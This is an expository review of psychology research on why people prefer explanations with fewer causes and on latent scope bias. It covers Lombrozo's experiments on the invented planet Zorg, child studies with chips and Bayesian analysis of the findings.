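# Preference for simpler explanations and latent scope bias in judging explanations

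## What makes one explanation simpler or broader than another?

Psychologists have found that people choosing between explanations of the same facts tend to prefer one that names a single cause to one that names several, sometimes even when the stated frequencies favor the explanation with several causes. People also tend to disfavor an explanation that predicts effects nobody has checked, a pattern called latent scope bias. Both findings compare what people choose with what they should conclude, which requires definitions of "simple" and "broad" precise enough to count causes and effects, and some probability theory to work out the right answer.

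### Counting causes

A doctor can explain a patient's two symptoms by one disease that causes both, or by two diseases that cause one each. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, based a task on this choice, set on the planet Zorg, where an alien named Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection always causes spots but never sore minttels. The doctor knows of no other cause of either symptom. Lombrozo invented the minttels so that readers would have little medical knowledge to draw on when judging whether the symptoms share a cause.

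In this setting, one explanation is simpler than another if it requires fewer causes to be present. "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" requires one cause, so it is simpler than "Treda has Morad's disease and a Humel infection", which requires two. Lombrozo took this measure from Newton, and liked it because it is easy to compute and fits people's existing tendency to focus on causes.

Counting causes is a narrow measure of simplicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* separates elegance, which concerns how few and how concise a theory's principles are, from parsimony, which concerns how few kinds of thing the theory says exist. The two can conflict. For example, when astronomers posited Neptune before they could observe it directly, they added a planet but avoided complicating the laws of celestial mechanics. Counting causes is closer to parsimony than to elegance. Lombrozo's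 *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* mentions two of the other possible measures: how short a description an explanation allows, and how inflexible it is.

### Bayes' rule and three causes

A base rate is how common a cause or an effect is in the population. If 50 of Zorg's 750 aliens have Tritchet's syndrome, its base rate is about 6.7%. The prior probability of an explanation is how probable it is before we consider the effects to be explained. If Treda is an alien picked at random from Zorg, the prior of "Treda has Tritchet's syndrome" is the base rate of the syndrome. The likelihood is how probable the observed effects would be if the explanation were true. The word has only this meaning here, though in everyday English it can mean any probability. The posterior probability, which is what a doctor wants to know, is how probable the explanation is once we consider the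 observed effects.

Bayes' rule connects these quantities. For two explanations H₁ and H₂ of the same evidence E, the handiest version is the odds form, in which posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)}$$

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is how many times more probable H₁ is than H₂ after seeing the evidence. The first fraction on the right, the prior odds, is the same comparison before seeing the evidence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence would be under H₁ than under H₂. When the likelihood ratio equals 1, both explanations predict the evidence equally well, so the odds don't change.

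Cause A produces both observed effects, cause B produces only the first, and cause C produces only the second. The causes are independent, meaning that having one does not change the chance of having another, so the probability of having both B and C is the product of their base rates. "A" and "B and C" each guarantee the two effects, so both explanations have a likelihood of 1 and their relative probability depends only on their priors.

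If every cause has a base rate of 10%, then A has a prior of 10%, and B and C together have a prior of 10% of 10%, or 1%. A is therefore ten times as probable as the pair. Whenever the three base rates are equal, a single cause is more probable than two, so preferring it is correct and requires no special taste for simplicity.

If the base rates are instead 5% for A and 30% each for B and C, the explanation with more causes is more likely, because the prior of B-and-C is 9% and the prior of A is 5%. Out of 10,000 people, 500 have A and 900 have both B and C. These groups share 45 people who have all three causes, so 1,355 people show both effects. Of those, about 37% have A and about 66% have B and C. The percentages add up to more than 100% because the 45 people with all three causes are counted in both groups.

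Those 45 people point to something the calculation leaves open. "A" here means that A is present, with no word on B or C, and "B and C" likewise leaves A undecided. Someone could instead read "A" as "A and nothing else". The figures then change:

| Base rates of A, B, C | A, others left open | B and C, A left open | A, with B and C absent | B and C, with A absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 10% | 1% | 8.1% | 0.9% |
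| 5%, 30%, 30% | 5% | 9% | 2.45% | 8.55% |

Both readings favor the same explanation in each row, but the closed reading is worse for A. The odds in favor of A fall from 10:1 to 9:1 in the top row, and the odds against it rise from 1.8:1 to about 3.5:1 in the bottom row. Lombrozo used the open reading in the calculations, arguing that participants understood the answers that way and that it is a more cautious test of whether people overvalue simplicity. Under the closed reading, with equal base rates of p, the odds of A alone against B and C alone are (1 − p) to p, so one cause is more probable than two only if each cause affects less than half the population. Lombrozo notes that this is a safe assumption about diseases, but it is not safe for causes in general.

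Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, draws a related distinction between two razors. Under the "razor of silence", we prefer "A" to "A and B" without judging whether B is true. Under the "razor of denial", we prefer "A and not B". Leaving B out needs no evidence about B, because "A and B" can never be more probable than "A", but denying B needs evidence, or at least a low base rate for B. Neither razor settles the choice between "A" and "B and C", which depends only on their probabilities because no explanation contains the other.

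In one version of Lombrozo's task, 50 of 750 aliens had Tritchet's syndrome, while 225 and 210 had the other two diseases. To compare the explanations, participants had to multiply 225/750 by 210/750, which gives 8.4% for the two diseases together, against 6.7% for Tritchet's syndrome alone. This calculation is valid only if the diseases are independent. To check whether people see them that way, Lombrozo asked twenty undergraduates whether someone with one disease is more or less likely to have another. Half answered "more" and half "less". People who saw no connection and guessed would split evenly, but so would two groups with opposite beliefs, so the result doesn't establish that people see the diseases as independent.

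### Observed effects and unchecked effects

Breadth, or scope, concerns the effects in an explanation, whereas simplicity concerns the causes. The manifest scope of an explanation is the set of observed effects it accounts for. If Cheryl is nauseous, tired and gaining weight, pregnancy accounts for all three effects, but a stomach virus accounts only for the nausea. William Whewell wrote about breadth in 1840 under the name "consilience".

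Khemlani, Sussman and Oppenheimer (2010), in *Harry Potter and the sorcerer's scope*, added a second kind, latent scope, which is the set of effects an explanation predicts whose presence or absence is unknown. In their everyday example, Lois painted her nails in the shower. She may have been afraid of spilling polish on an antique bathroom rug, or she may be obsessive-compulsive. If she is obsessive-compulsive, one might also expect her to wash her hands many times a day and keep checking that the door is locked, but we aren't told whether she does. Both explanations account for the nail painting, but the diagnosis also predicts these other behaviors, so it is the broad explanation and the rug is the narrow one.

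Manifest scope counts in an explanation's favor through the likelihood, which is the probability of the observations if the explanation is true. If Cheryl has only a stomach virus, her fatigue and weight gain are coincidences, and the full set of symptoms is improbable. Latent scope counts neither for nor against an explanation. *Revisiting the narrow latent scope bias in explanatory reasoning* (Stephan, 2023) illustrates this with a scenario from earlier work. Half the members of the fictional Tokolo tribe are hunters and half are spear fishermen. All of them carry spears, and the fishermen also carry nets. If a traveler meets a tribesman with a spear and doesn't know whether he has a net, the man is equally likely to be a hunter or a fisherman.

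The prior odds are 1, because the groups are equally large. The likelihood ratio is also 1, because hunters and fishermen are both certain to have a spear. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 1, so the right answer is 50:50. In a tribe of fifty hunters and fifty fishermen, for example, seeing a spear rules out none of them.

If the traveler could check for a net, finding one would prove the man a fisherman, and finding none would prove him a hunter. But before the check, each result has a probability of one half, so the two possible revisions cancel out and the odds stay even. People in these experiments often give a different answer, usually one that favors the hunter.

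The benchmark depends on what the story stipulates, including the base rates. In one of the medical problems Khemlani and colleagues devised, a doctor sees about 750 patients a year, of whom 75 have a disease that raises one blood marker and 38 have a disease that raises that marker and another. If only the result for the shared marker is back, the narrow explanation is about twice as probable, and swapping the two base rates would make the broad one twice as probable. The causes must also produce the observed effect equally reliably, which is why careful versions of the task use the wording "always causes" instead of "causes". And the traveler must be as likely not to know about the net with a fisherman as with a hunter, an assumption that critics of the bias dispute.

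### What Ockham, Newton and Thagard recommended

Philosophers recommended simplicity and breadth long before anyone ran these experiments, and their advice can seem to make calculating probabilities unnecessary. William of Ockham wrote in the fourteenth century that "plurality should not be posited without necessity", an idea Sober finds in many medieval philosophers. Newton's rule in *The Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy, excerpts* was to admit only causes that are both true and sufficient to explain what appears, since "Nature is pleased with simplicity". He based this rule on his belief that God made the laws of nature. The case for breadth rests on evidence rather than theology. Thagard (2010), in *Explanatory coherence*, a paper first printed in 1989, proposed that a hypothesis coheres with the propositions it explains, so a hypothesis that explains more of what people have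 observed has more support.

None of these principles justifies ignoring base rates. Ockham and Newton object to surplus causes, and neither cause in "B and C" is surplus, because each produces an effect that the other cannot. Newton's rule also requires causes to be true, and whether a rare disease is present is still in question. Thagard's maxim to prefer the hypothesis that explains more begins with "other things being equal", and other things are not equal when base rates differ. The maxim also concerns evidence in hand, so it does not apply to a net that nobody has looked for.

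Bayes' rule gives a more general reason. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that simplicity affects an explanation's prior probability, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for the prior when nobody knows how common the causes are. Once an experimenter has stated the base rates of independent causes, those rates fix the priors, and a bonus for having fewer causes would distort them. Even as a stand-in, simplicity has critics, including Karl Popper, who objected that simpler theories are often less probable than complex ones.

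Thagard's theory is harder to reconcile with this than the maxim is. Lombrozo treats it as a non-probabilistic account on which people should pick the simpler explanation regardless of the base rates, and Thagard, in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, denies that the probabilistic approach makes the theory unnecessary. Lombrozo's version can be tested as a prediction about what people do, but as advice for Treda's doctor it would give the wrong answer whenever the two diseases are common enough.

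### Satisfying, probable, or forced

Experimenters have asked people in three ways to choose between explanations, and only some of the answers can be marked right or wrong. Lombrozo mostly asked for the "most satisfying" explanation, deliberately choosing words that signal a subjective judgment. Asking for the "most likely" one might have shown participants which standard to apply. But people can find an explanation satisfying for reasons that have little to do with its truth. For example, Stephan points out that when the effects are painful symptoms, an explanation that predicts fewer of them is better news for the patient.

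Bayes' rule applies directly when people are asked which explanation is more probable. Khemlani and colleagues had people rate each explanation separately, from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely), so anyone who thought the two equally probable could give them the same number. Stephan used a single eleven-point scale running from one explanation to the other, with the midpoint labeled 50:50.

The remaining method is forced choice, where people must name one explanation and cannot call it a tie. This does little harm in the three-cause example. Anyone who accepts nine-to-five odds should pick B-and-C, so a group of such people should pick it unanimously, not split nine to five. In the Tokolo tribesman example, the correct answer is that the odds are even, but forced choice doesn't allow that answer. People who know the odds are even still have to say "hunter" or "fisherman", so even a slight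 consideration can decide their response. If the same consideration occurs to most of the group, the vote will be lopsided even though every one of them would have said 50:50 if allowed.

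## Do people choose one cause when the base rates favor two?

One cause is usually more probable than several, so people who prefer a single cause may only be following the probabilities. In *Explanatory coherence in social explanations*, Read and Marcus-Newhall (1993) told people that Cheryl felt tired, had gained weight and had an upset stomach. One explanation was that she was pregnant. Another combined three causes: she had mononucleosis, had stopped exercising and had a virus. People rated pregnancy as both more probable and a better explanation. Thagard's theory predicts this result because it favors explanations that need fewer propositions.

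As Lombrozo points out, someone with no preference for simplicity would give the same ratings. If the four conditions are independent and about equally common, pregnancy is more probable than all three of the others occurring together. Read and Marcus-Newhall also asked people how probable each condition was on its own. In every story, the product of the probabilities people gave for the three conditions was lower than the probability they gave for the single cause.

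In a master's thesis called *The psychology of explanation*, Lagnado (1994) tested whether people prefer simpler explanations when they are told the probabilities. Twenty computer science graduate students read about a patient with two symptoms, along with the chance of having one disease that causes both and the chance of having two diseases that cause one each. Most chose the single disease when it was more probable and the pair when the pair was more probable. When the chances were equal, most called the explanations equally good. These students showed no preference for simplicity, but each saw the same problem three times with only the probabilities changed. This made the study's purpose easy to guess, and Lagnado acknowledged that it rules out strong conclusions.

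### A head start of about four to one

Lombrozo gave each person the problem of Treda, an alien with sore minttels and purple spots, only once. In the first experiment, 48 students chose between explanations that differed in either simplicity or probability. Some students read the story with no base rates, and 96% of them chose Tritchet's syndrome, the single cause of both symptoms. Others read about two diseases that each cause both symptoms, one affecting 50 of 750 aliens and the other 73, and 92% chose the more common one.

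The 96% is not evidence of a bias, because anyone who assumed the three diseases were about equally common was right to choose one. Many of the students seem to have reasoned this way. Of those who chose the single disease, 39% said that one disease was more probable than two, another 39% said that one was enough to account for the symptoms, and 17% mentioned simplicity.

In the second experiment, 144 students read the same story with base rates added. Tritchet's syndrome always affected 50 of the 750 aliens. There were eight versions, each read by 18 students. The other two diseases affected 50 aliens each in the first version, rising to 610 and 620 in the last. If the diseases are independent, one cause is 15 times as probable as two in the first version and a tenth as probable in the last.

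Overall, 71% of the students chose the single cause. The base rates did affect their choices. When the odds were 15:1 in favor of the single cause, 17 of 18 students chose it, but 7 of 18 still chose it when two causes were ten times as probable.

To measure the preference, Lombrozo fitted a logistic regression, which amounts to this equation:

$$\ln\frac{\text{share choosing one cause}}{\text{share choosing two}} = c + s \times \ln\frac{P(\text{one cause})}{P(\text{two causes})}$$

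The slope *s* is how strongly choices respond to the base rates, and the constant *c* is the advantage one cause has before the base rates are considered. A group whose choices exactly tracked the probabilities would have a slope of 1 and a constant of 0. The students' slope was 0.795 and their constant was 1.306. They therefore chose as if they had started out thinking one cause was about 3.7 times as probable as two (*e*^1.306 ≈ 3.7). The 95% confidence interval for this ratio is 2.3 to 6, and a ratio of 3.7 is equivalent to a prior probability of 79% for one cause.

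The table sets the students' choices in five of the eight versions beside what two simple rules predict.

| Odds of one cause to two | Choosing one cause, if choices track the odds | The same with a fourfold head start | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:1 | 94% | 98% | 94% |
| 9:10 | 47% | 78% | 89% |
| 2:3 | 40% | 73% | 61% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| 1:10 | 9% | 29% | 39% |

When the odds of one cause against two are 1:2, a fourfold advantage for one cause changes them to 4:2, which predicts that 67% of participants will choose one cause, and 67% did. At 1:10, the same advantage changes the odds to 4:10, which predicts 29%, but 39% chose one cause. The regression predicts 37%, which is closer, because its slope below 1 makes the curve flatter.

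Lombrozo found that the slope of 0.795 did not differ reliably from 1, and concluded that people weigh base rates properly but start from a prior that favors simplicity. With so few students per version, though, the data are consistent with any slope from about 0.4 to 1.2. If the true slope were near 0.4, people would be giving base rates much too little weight, and that would explain some of the simple choices at 1:10 without a preference for single causes.

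The fourfold figure also describes the group better than it describes any one person. It assumes probability matching, in which people choose each explanation in proportion to how probable they think it is. If people instead always choose the explanation they think more probable, the seven students who chose one cause at 1:10 each gave that explanation a head start of more than tenfold, and the other eleven gave it less.

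A few students misread the story's statement that Morad's disease never causes purple spots. They took it to mean that an alien with Morad's disease can't have purple spots, even if it also has a disease that causes them, which would make the two-disease explanation impossible. Judging by the reasons they gave, 17 of the 144 students may have made this mistake or a similar one, and all 17 chose the single cause. Without them the head start shrinks from 3.7 to about 3.2, so misreading explains only a small part of it.

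Poor arithmetic doesn't explain the result either. On a separate problem that required multiplying two probabilities, 69% of the students got the right answer, and they were hardly more likely than the rest to choose two diseases.

People may not have believed that the diseases were independent. If they thought having one disease made another less likely, they would expect two diseases together to be rarer than the multiplication implies, and choosing one would be more reasonable. *Simplicity in Explanation* (Lombrozo and Rutstein, 2004), an earlier report of the same line of work, describes asking twenty students about two diseases "with similar symptoms"; 80% said that having one makes the other less likely. In Lombrozo's later check, twenty students split evenly on whether one disease makes another more or less likely.

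Lombrozo and Rutstein then looked for a subject on which people believe the opposite. They settled on books, since 80% of those asked thought that someone who has read a book is more likely to have read another on a similar topic. They rewrote the alien story with books in place of diseases and knowledge of facts in place of symptoms. One book contained both facts, and two others contained one each. At odds of 2:3, 11 of 24 students chose the single book, and 11 of another 24 chose the single disease. If beliefs about independence drove the preference, fewer students should have chosen the single book than the single disease. The results show no sign of this, though groups of 24 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

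Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, note that the answer options could also be read in the closed sense, where any disease not mentioned is absent, and argue that people tend to ignore absent causes. In the 1:10 version, most aliens have Morad's disease and most have a Humel infection, so very few have Tritchet's syndrome without either of the others. Under the closed reading, the odds against the single cause are about 290 to 1.

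### Remembering a rare disease as common

Written numbers can lead people to treat the story as a math problem, so in the third experiment Lombrozo showed 108 students the aliens instead. For each disease, a computer displayed 75 aliens over ten screens, for two seconds per screen, and a sign such as yellow eyes marked the aliens that had the disease. The students saw each disease separately, so they didn't learn how often two diseases occurred together.

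Their choices resembled those in the second experiment. When two causes were twice as probable, 56% chose one, and when two were ten times as probable, 41% did. Lombrozo had removed ten people who misread the story, so misreading can't account for the 41%. The largest change was at 9:10, where 59% chose one cause, compared with 89% on paper. The head start fell to a little over 2, or a prior of 68%. The slope was 0.62, this time clearly below 1, so the students did underuse the frequencies they had seen.

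The students also estimated how common each disease was. The disease that caused both symptoms always had a true frequency of about 7%. At odds of 1:2, students who had chosen this disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while those who had chosen two diseases estimated it at 8%. At 1:10 the averages were 29% and 10%, but the estimates varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant. The difference was clear when the two conditions were analyzed together. Students who chose one disease and those who chose two did not differ in their estimates for the other diseases.

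An error this large can make the less likely explanation seem more likely. At a ratio of 1:2, the two other diseases should occur together in about 13% of aliens, so someone who believes that the single cause affects 19% would be right, given that belief, to choose it.

Either the choice distorted the estimate or a mistaken estimate led to the choice. Lombrozo favored the first account because the overestimates appeared only where the single cause was improbable, whereas people who misjudged frequencies should have done so in every condition. Part of that comparison has very little data behind it, since 26 of the 27 students at 15:1 chose the single cause, leaving only one to compare them with. A later experiment, in which some people estimated before they chose, gives better evidence.

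### Stating how often two diseases occur together

In the second and third experiments, students had to work out how many aliens had both diseases. For the fourth, Lombrozo added a paragraph to the 2:3 version giving the number of aliens with each pair of diseases. Students now knew that 50 aliens had the single-cause disease and about 73 had both of the other diseases. Only 4 of 24 students (17%) chose the single cause, compared with 61% at the same odds in the second experiment.

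Lombrozo concluded that people use simplicity to estimate a probability they don't know, and stop doing so once they're told it. However, besides saving the students a multiplication, the added paragraph told them that the two diseases occur together about as often as independent diseases would. It also told them that an alien can have both, which rules out the misreading described above. The experiment can't separate these three effects.

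Stating the numbers might also have led students to think the right answer depended on probability. To test this, Lombrozo gave another 24 students the original story but asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. Eleven (46%) still chose the single cause, significantly more than the 17%. In this group, students who had failed the multiplication problem were more likely to choose the single cause, so some of them may have preferred it because they didn't know how to combine the base rates.

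The 46% is not significantly lower than the 61%, but these samples are too small to show that the wording makes no difference. Lombrozo and Rutstein had also got 46% using the "most satisfying" wording with diseases at the same odds, so the share varied by 15 points between two groups of students who answered nearly the same question. 46% is also close to the 40% that probability matching would produce if the simpler explanation had no head start. Probability matching is still a mistake, because people who want the most likely explanation should choose two diseases every time.

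*Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations*, a recent preprint, disputes the idea that people prefer simpler explanations because they assign them higher prior probabilities. In its experiments, mathematical errors biased people's estimates of prior probabilities toward the explanation with more causes. Some of their estimates of posterior probabilities were biased toward the simpler explanation, but that bias disappeared when the complex explanation was presented in a form that was easier to understand, or when people had seen several similar problems, even though the number of causes stayed the same. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed fourfold prior in favor of fewer causes. They also help explain the results from Lagnado's students, who saw the problem three times and were given the joint probability.

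### Children and adults with a bag of chips

Bonawitz and Lombrozo (2012), in *Occam's Rattle*, turned the alien problem into a game for children of about four and five. A red chip turned on a toy's light, a green chip turned on its fan, and a blue chip turned on both. The child helped count the chips. The experimenter then poured them into an opaque bag and knocked it over, apparently by accident, and both the light and the fan came on. The experimenter said that one or two chips had probably fallen into the toy and asked the child which ones.

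The bag always held one blue chip, and the number of red and green chips set the odds. Sixteen children and sixteen adults took part in each condition.

| Odds of blue to red and green | Red chips, green chips | Children: blue | Children: red and green | Children: other | Adults: blue | Adults: red and green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 3, 3 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| 1:2 | 6, 6 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
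| 1:4 | 12, 12 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 13 |
| 1:6 | 18, 18 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 15 |

The children behaved much like Lombrozo's students. At even odds they strongly favored the blue chip, and fewer chose it as the odds moved against it. With 18 red and 18 green chips in the bag, five of the sixteen children still said the blue one had fallen in.

Perhaps the children assumed that a tipped bag is more likely to drop one chip than two, or matched the red chip to the toy's red bulb. Bonawitz and Lombrozo tested new children using different colors and a mechanical claw, which the experimenter said was equally likely to pick up one chip or two. At even odds, ten of 20 children named the single chip and five named the pair. At 1:6, six named the single chip and 13 named the pair, so the children's answers still varied with the odds. Bonawitz and Lombrozo report a significant preference for the single chip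 at even odds, but 15 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as ten to five about three times in ten.

The adults followed the probabilities. If they had given the simpler explanation a fourfold advantage over what the odds warranted, about 80% would have said "blue" at even odds, but 38% did. At odds of 1:6, 40% would have said so, but one in sixteen did. Bonawitz and Lombrozo suggest that the adults could work out the relative probabilities in this task and so didn't need to rely on simplicity. That is plausible, since one blue chip among 36 others is easier to grasp than the product of two base rates. The adults were also asked a factual question, "What fell into the toy?", whereas people playing the aliens' doctor had to say which explanation was most satisfying.

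The 1:1 odds in the table also assume the open reading, in which "blue" includes cases where a blue chip fell in with another chip. The chance that a blue chip fell in alone was about 7%, and the chance that a red and a green chip fell in was 21%. So on the closed reading ("blue" means only a blue chip), the adults were right to lean toward two chips, and the children's preference for the blue chip was a larger error than it would be at 1:1 odds. On either reading, adults do not apply the fourfold head start to every problem.

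### Which causes people count

In all these tasks, the explanation with fewer causes also has fewer causes that nothing else explains, but the two counts can differ. For example, Billy might be tired and losing weight because of insomnia and a poor appetite. If the insomnia and poor appetite arose separately, there are two causes, both unexplained. If depression brought on both, there are three causes, but only the depression is unexplained. Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, call the total number of causes "node simplicity", by which the first explanation is simpler, and the number of unexplained causes "root simplicity", by which the second is simpler.

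An experiment set on planet Zorg tested whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes in total or fewer unexplained causes, using two arrangements of diseases. In the first arrangement, Tritchet's disease and Morad's disease together caused Treda's symptoms, and Hummel's disease could cause both of those diseases. Participants chose between an explanation in which Treda had Hummel's disease, which led to the other two, and one in which Treda didn't have Hummel's disease and had developed the other two independently. The explanation with Hummel's disease has three causes, only one of them unexplained, while the other has two causes, both unexplained. In this arrangement, 83% of participants chose the explanation with Hummel's disease.

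The second arrangement was a chain. Only Tritchet's disease caused the symptoms directly, and Hummel's disease was one of several causes of Tritchet's. Both explanations had one unexplained cause, and people split about evenly, with 44% including Hummel's disease. If they had been counting all the causes, they would have left Hummel's disease out in both arrangements.

This experiment had only 36 participants and, like Lombrozo's first, gave no frequencies. Participants may have thought it unlikely that Treda would develop two diseases independently. In a second experiment, 291 participants first saw 120 aliens in groups of ten, with each alien's diseases marked. In one condition, 36 aliens had Tritchet's and Morad's diseases without Hummel's, and 18 had all three, so the explanation without Hummel's disease was twice as probable. Still, 69% chose the explanation that included Hummel's disease.

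Across the five conditions with this arrangement, people's choices corresponded to prior odds of about 2.2 to 1 in favor of the explanation with fewer unexplained causes. That is a prior probability of 69%, close to the 68% from Lombrozo's computer task. In the chain arrangement, choices tracked the frequencies and showed no prior preference for either explanation.

These participants had seen how often the diseases occurred together, and the options stated which diseases were absent. The preference therefore doesn't depend on people having to multiply base rates, or on whether they take an unmentioned disease to be absent. Stating the joint frequencies removed most of the preference in Lombrozo's fourth experiment, but the printed numbers "73" and "50" are easier to compare than groups of ten aliens shown for 3.5 seconds each, with no totals given.

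Few people gave simplicity as the reason for their choice. In the second experiment 25 did, and 22 of them gave it for choosing the explanation with fewer causes in total. People may therefore call an explanation simple when it has fewer causes in total, even though their choices depend on how many of the causes are unexplained.

A third experiment, with 168 people, tested whether the choice or the mistaken estimate comes first. Half chose an explanation and then recalled how many aliens had each combination of diseases, and the other half recalled the numbers first. Where the evidence didn't already favor Hummel's disease, people who chose it overestimated the number of cases that supported it, especially if they had chosen before recalling. Pacer and Lombrozo assigned the order at random, so this is good evidence that committing to an explanation distorts memory of the data. It also makes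 Lombrozo's account of the earlier overestimates more credible.

A fourth experiment kept the odds at 2:1 against Hummel's disease and varied how strongly it influenced the other two diseases. In the weak version, 46% of aliens with Hummel's disease had both of the others, compared with 44% of aliens without it. In the strong version, the figures were 95% and 36%. People chose the explanation with Hummel's disease more often when the link was stronger, though its odds were the same. Even in the weak version, where Hummel's disease had almost no influence on the other two, about half chose that explanation, compared with the third that probability matching predicts.

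The main weakness of these four experiments is that they exclude so many people. The figures above cover only the 43% to 57% of participants who passed the reading checks. The results were very similar when looser criteria let some of the others back in. Still, the findings describe people who read carefully enough to distinguish three invented diseases.

### Beyond students and invented diseases

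Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reviewed eleven papers on the choice between fewer and more causes. Five reported a preference for simplicity beyond what the probabilities justified, at least in some conditions. Lombrozo is an author of four. The fifth, by Shimojo and colleagues (2020), found the preference only when simplicity was salient. Some of the other papers had no probabilities to compare people's choices with, and one found that people preferred more causes.

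Newer studies have larger samples than Lombrozo's. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a conference abstract by Liquin and Lombrozo, covers 544 adults. As its title indicates, the preference for simple explanations varied with how the causes were arranged and what people knew about the probabilities.

*The Allure of Simplicity* reports experiments with 1,312 participants in which labeling an explanation "simplest" could draw people to it more than the base rates warranted. Labels such as "most complex" and "most unifying" had no consistent effect. The "simplest" label had less influence when the explanations were more familiar and less mathematical. Invented diseases with symptoms such as sore minttels may therefore have made simple explanations more appealing than they would be in a case people knew something about.

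## Why do explanations with fewer causes seem better?

Lombrozo's fourfold figure measures how strongly people favor a single cause, but not why. People may take fewer causes as a sign that an explanation is more probable. They may overlook causes that an explanation says are absent. Or they may judge an explanation as they would a method, preferring the one that gets the result with less. Psychologists have tested these ideas and a rival one, that the number of causes matters only because explanations with more causes are harder to think about.

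### A cue to probability

Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, investigated how the number of causes affects people's judgments of an explanation. Having fewer causes might raise people's estimate of the explanation's prior probability or its likelihood. It might instead raise their estimate of the posterior directly, as a shortcut that avoids calculating it from the prior and likelihood. Or people might find a simpler explanation more satisfying without thinking it more probable.

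In the first study, 233 American adults read three problems like Treda's, with no base rates. Some rated the probability of each explanation from 0% to 100%, and the others rated how satisfying it was on a 100-point scale. Everyone then estimated how likely a random alien was to have the single disease or the pair, and how likely an alien with that disease or pair was to show both symptoms. These estimates are the prior and the likelihood, the two inputs to Bayes' rule. On average, participants gave the single disease a higher prior than the pair (33% versus 23%) and a higher likelihood (81% versus 66%).

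In a second study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave each of another 233 people the priors and likelihoods that one participant in the first study had estimated. They then used a statistical model to work out how much of the preference for one disease remained after accounting for these numbers.

| Lead of the single disease, in points out of 100 | People estimated the numbers | People received the numbers |
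|---|---|---|
| Probability ratings | 35 | 21 |
| Probability ratings, after adjustment | 28 | 13 |
| Satisfaction ratings | 37 | 28 |
| Satisfaction ratings, after adjustment | 28 | 24 |

Supplying the numbers cut the adjusted lead in probability ratings by about half, as expected if people rely more on simplicity when the calculation is harder. The adjusted lead in satisfaction ratings hardly changed. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.049), but the two kinds of rating also responded differently to the stated prior. A ten-point rise in the prior raised probability ratings by about five points and satisfaction ratings by about two. Some of the appeal of simple explanations therefore seems largely unrelated to probability. This matters for Lombrozo's experiments because participants in most of them were asked for the "most satisfying" explanation.

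The adjusted figures may overstate how far people went beyond their own estimates. Bayes' rule compares explanations by ratios, while the statistical model adds and subtracts points. The average estimates give prior odds of about 1.5 to 1 in favor of the single disease and a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so the posterior odds are about 1.8 to 1. If exactly one of the two explanations is true, those odds mean probabilities of 64% and 36%, a lead of 28 points. The actual lead was 35 points when people estimated the numbers and 21 when they received them. This check is rough because averages hide differences between people. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo also tried a model in which an explanation's prior and likelihood could multiply, and it made almost no difference. But that model still doesn't compare each explanation with its rival, and that comparison produces most of the 28 points.

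The estimated priors are also odd. If each disease affects 33% of aliens and the diseases are independent, 11% should have both, not the 23% that participants estimated. Participants did not estimate the two diseases separately, so they may have thought each was more common than the single disease. Otherwise, they gave the pair too high a prior. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* found errors in that direction. The two sets of results may agree better than they appear to, because people can rate one disease as more probable than two and still underestimate how much more probable it is.

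### Why one disease might fit the symptoms better

It is less obvious why people gave the single disease a higher likelihood. Wojtowicz and DeDeo supply a way to think about this. They take the logarithm of Bayes' rule, which turns its multiplications into additions, and give each term the name of something people value in explanations. For an explanation H and two effects e₁ and e₂:

$$\log P(H \mid e_1, e_2) = \underbrace{\log P(e_1 \mid H) + \log P(e_2 \mid H)}_{\text{descriptiveness}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(e_1, e_2 \mid H)}{P(e_1 \mid H)\,P(e_2 \mid H)}}_{\text{co-explanation}} + \underbrace{\log P(H)}_{\text{simplicity and other priors}} + \text{constant}$$

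Descriptiveness is how well the explanation predicts each effect by itself. Co-explanation is the amount added for predicting that the effects occur together. The two add up to the log of the likelihood. The constant is the same for every explanation, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

Suppose a disease causes both of its symptoms in 80% of patients and neither in the rest. Each symptom has a probability of 80%, and so does the combination. If two diseases instead each cause one of the symptoms, independently and 80% of the time, the combination has a probability of only 64%. Descriptiveness is the same in both cases because each symptom is still 80% likely, but co-explanation makes the combination 1.25 times as likely under the single disease.

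Those figures are close to participants' average likelihoods of 81% and 66%. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that people expected the symptoms of one disease to occur together. Samuel Johnson and colleagues had earlier found the opposite, that people gave higher likelihoods to explanations with more causes. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results in a supplementary study and traced the difference partly to wording that changed how closely the symptoms seemed to be linked. If so, people were reasoning about how diseases work, and the number of causes had no fixed effect on the likelihood.

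In Lombrozo's task, both explanations have a likelihood of 1. The log of 1 is 0, so descriptiveness and co-explanation are both zero and only the prior remains. Wojtowicz and DeDeo interpret Lombrozo's data as showing a constant penalty for elaborate explanations, which corresponds to the constant *c* in the regression. They attribute the rest of people's choices to descriptiveness, but by their own definitions the base rates belong in the prior.

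Their framework is more useful for sorting the possible influences than for predicting how strong each one is. They define simplicity as any measure of how straightforward an explanation is, and this definition is compatible with a head start of two, four or forty. They also suggest reasons to value simplicity that are unrelated to truth: simple explanations are easier to remember, teach and apply without mistakes.

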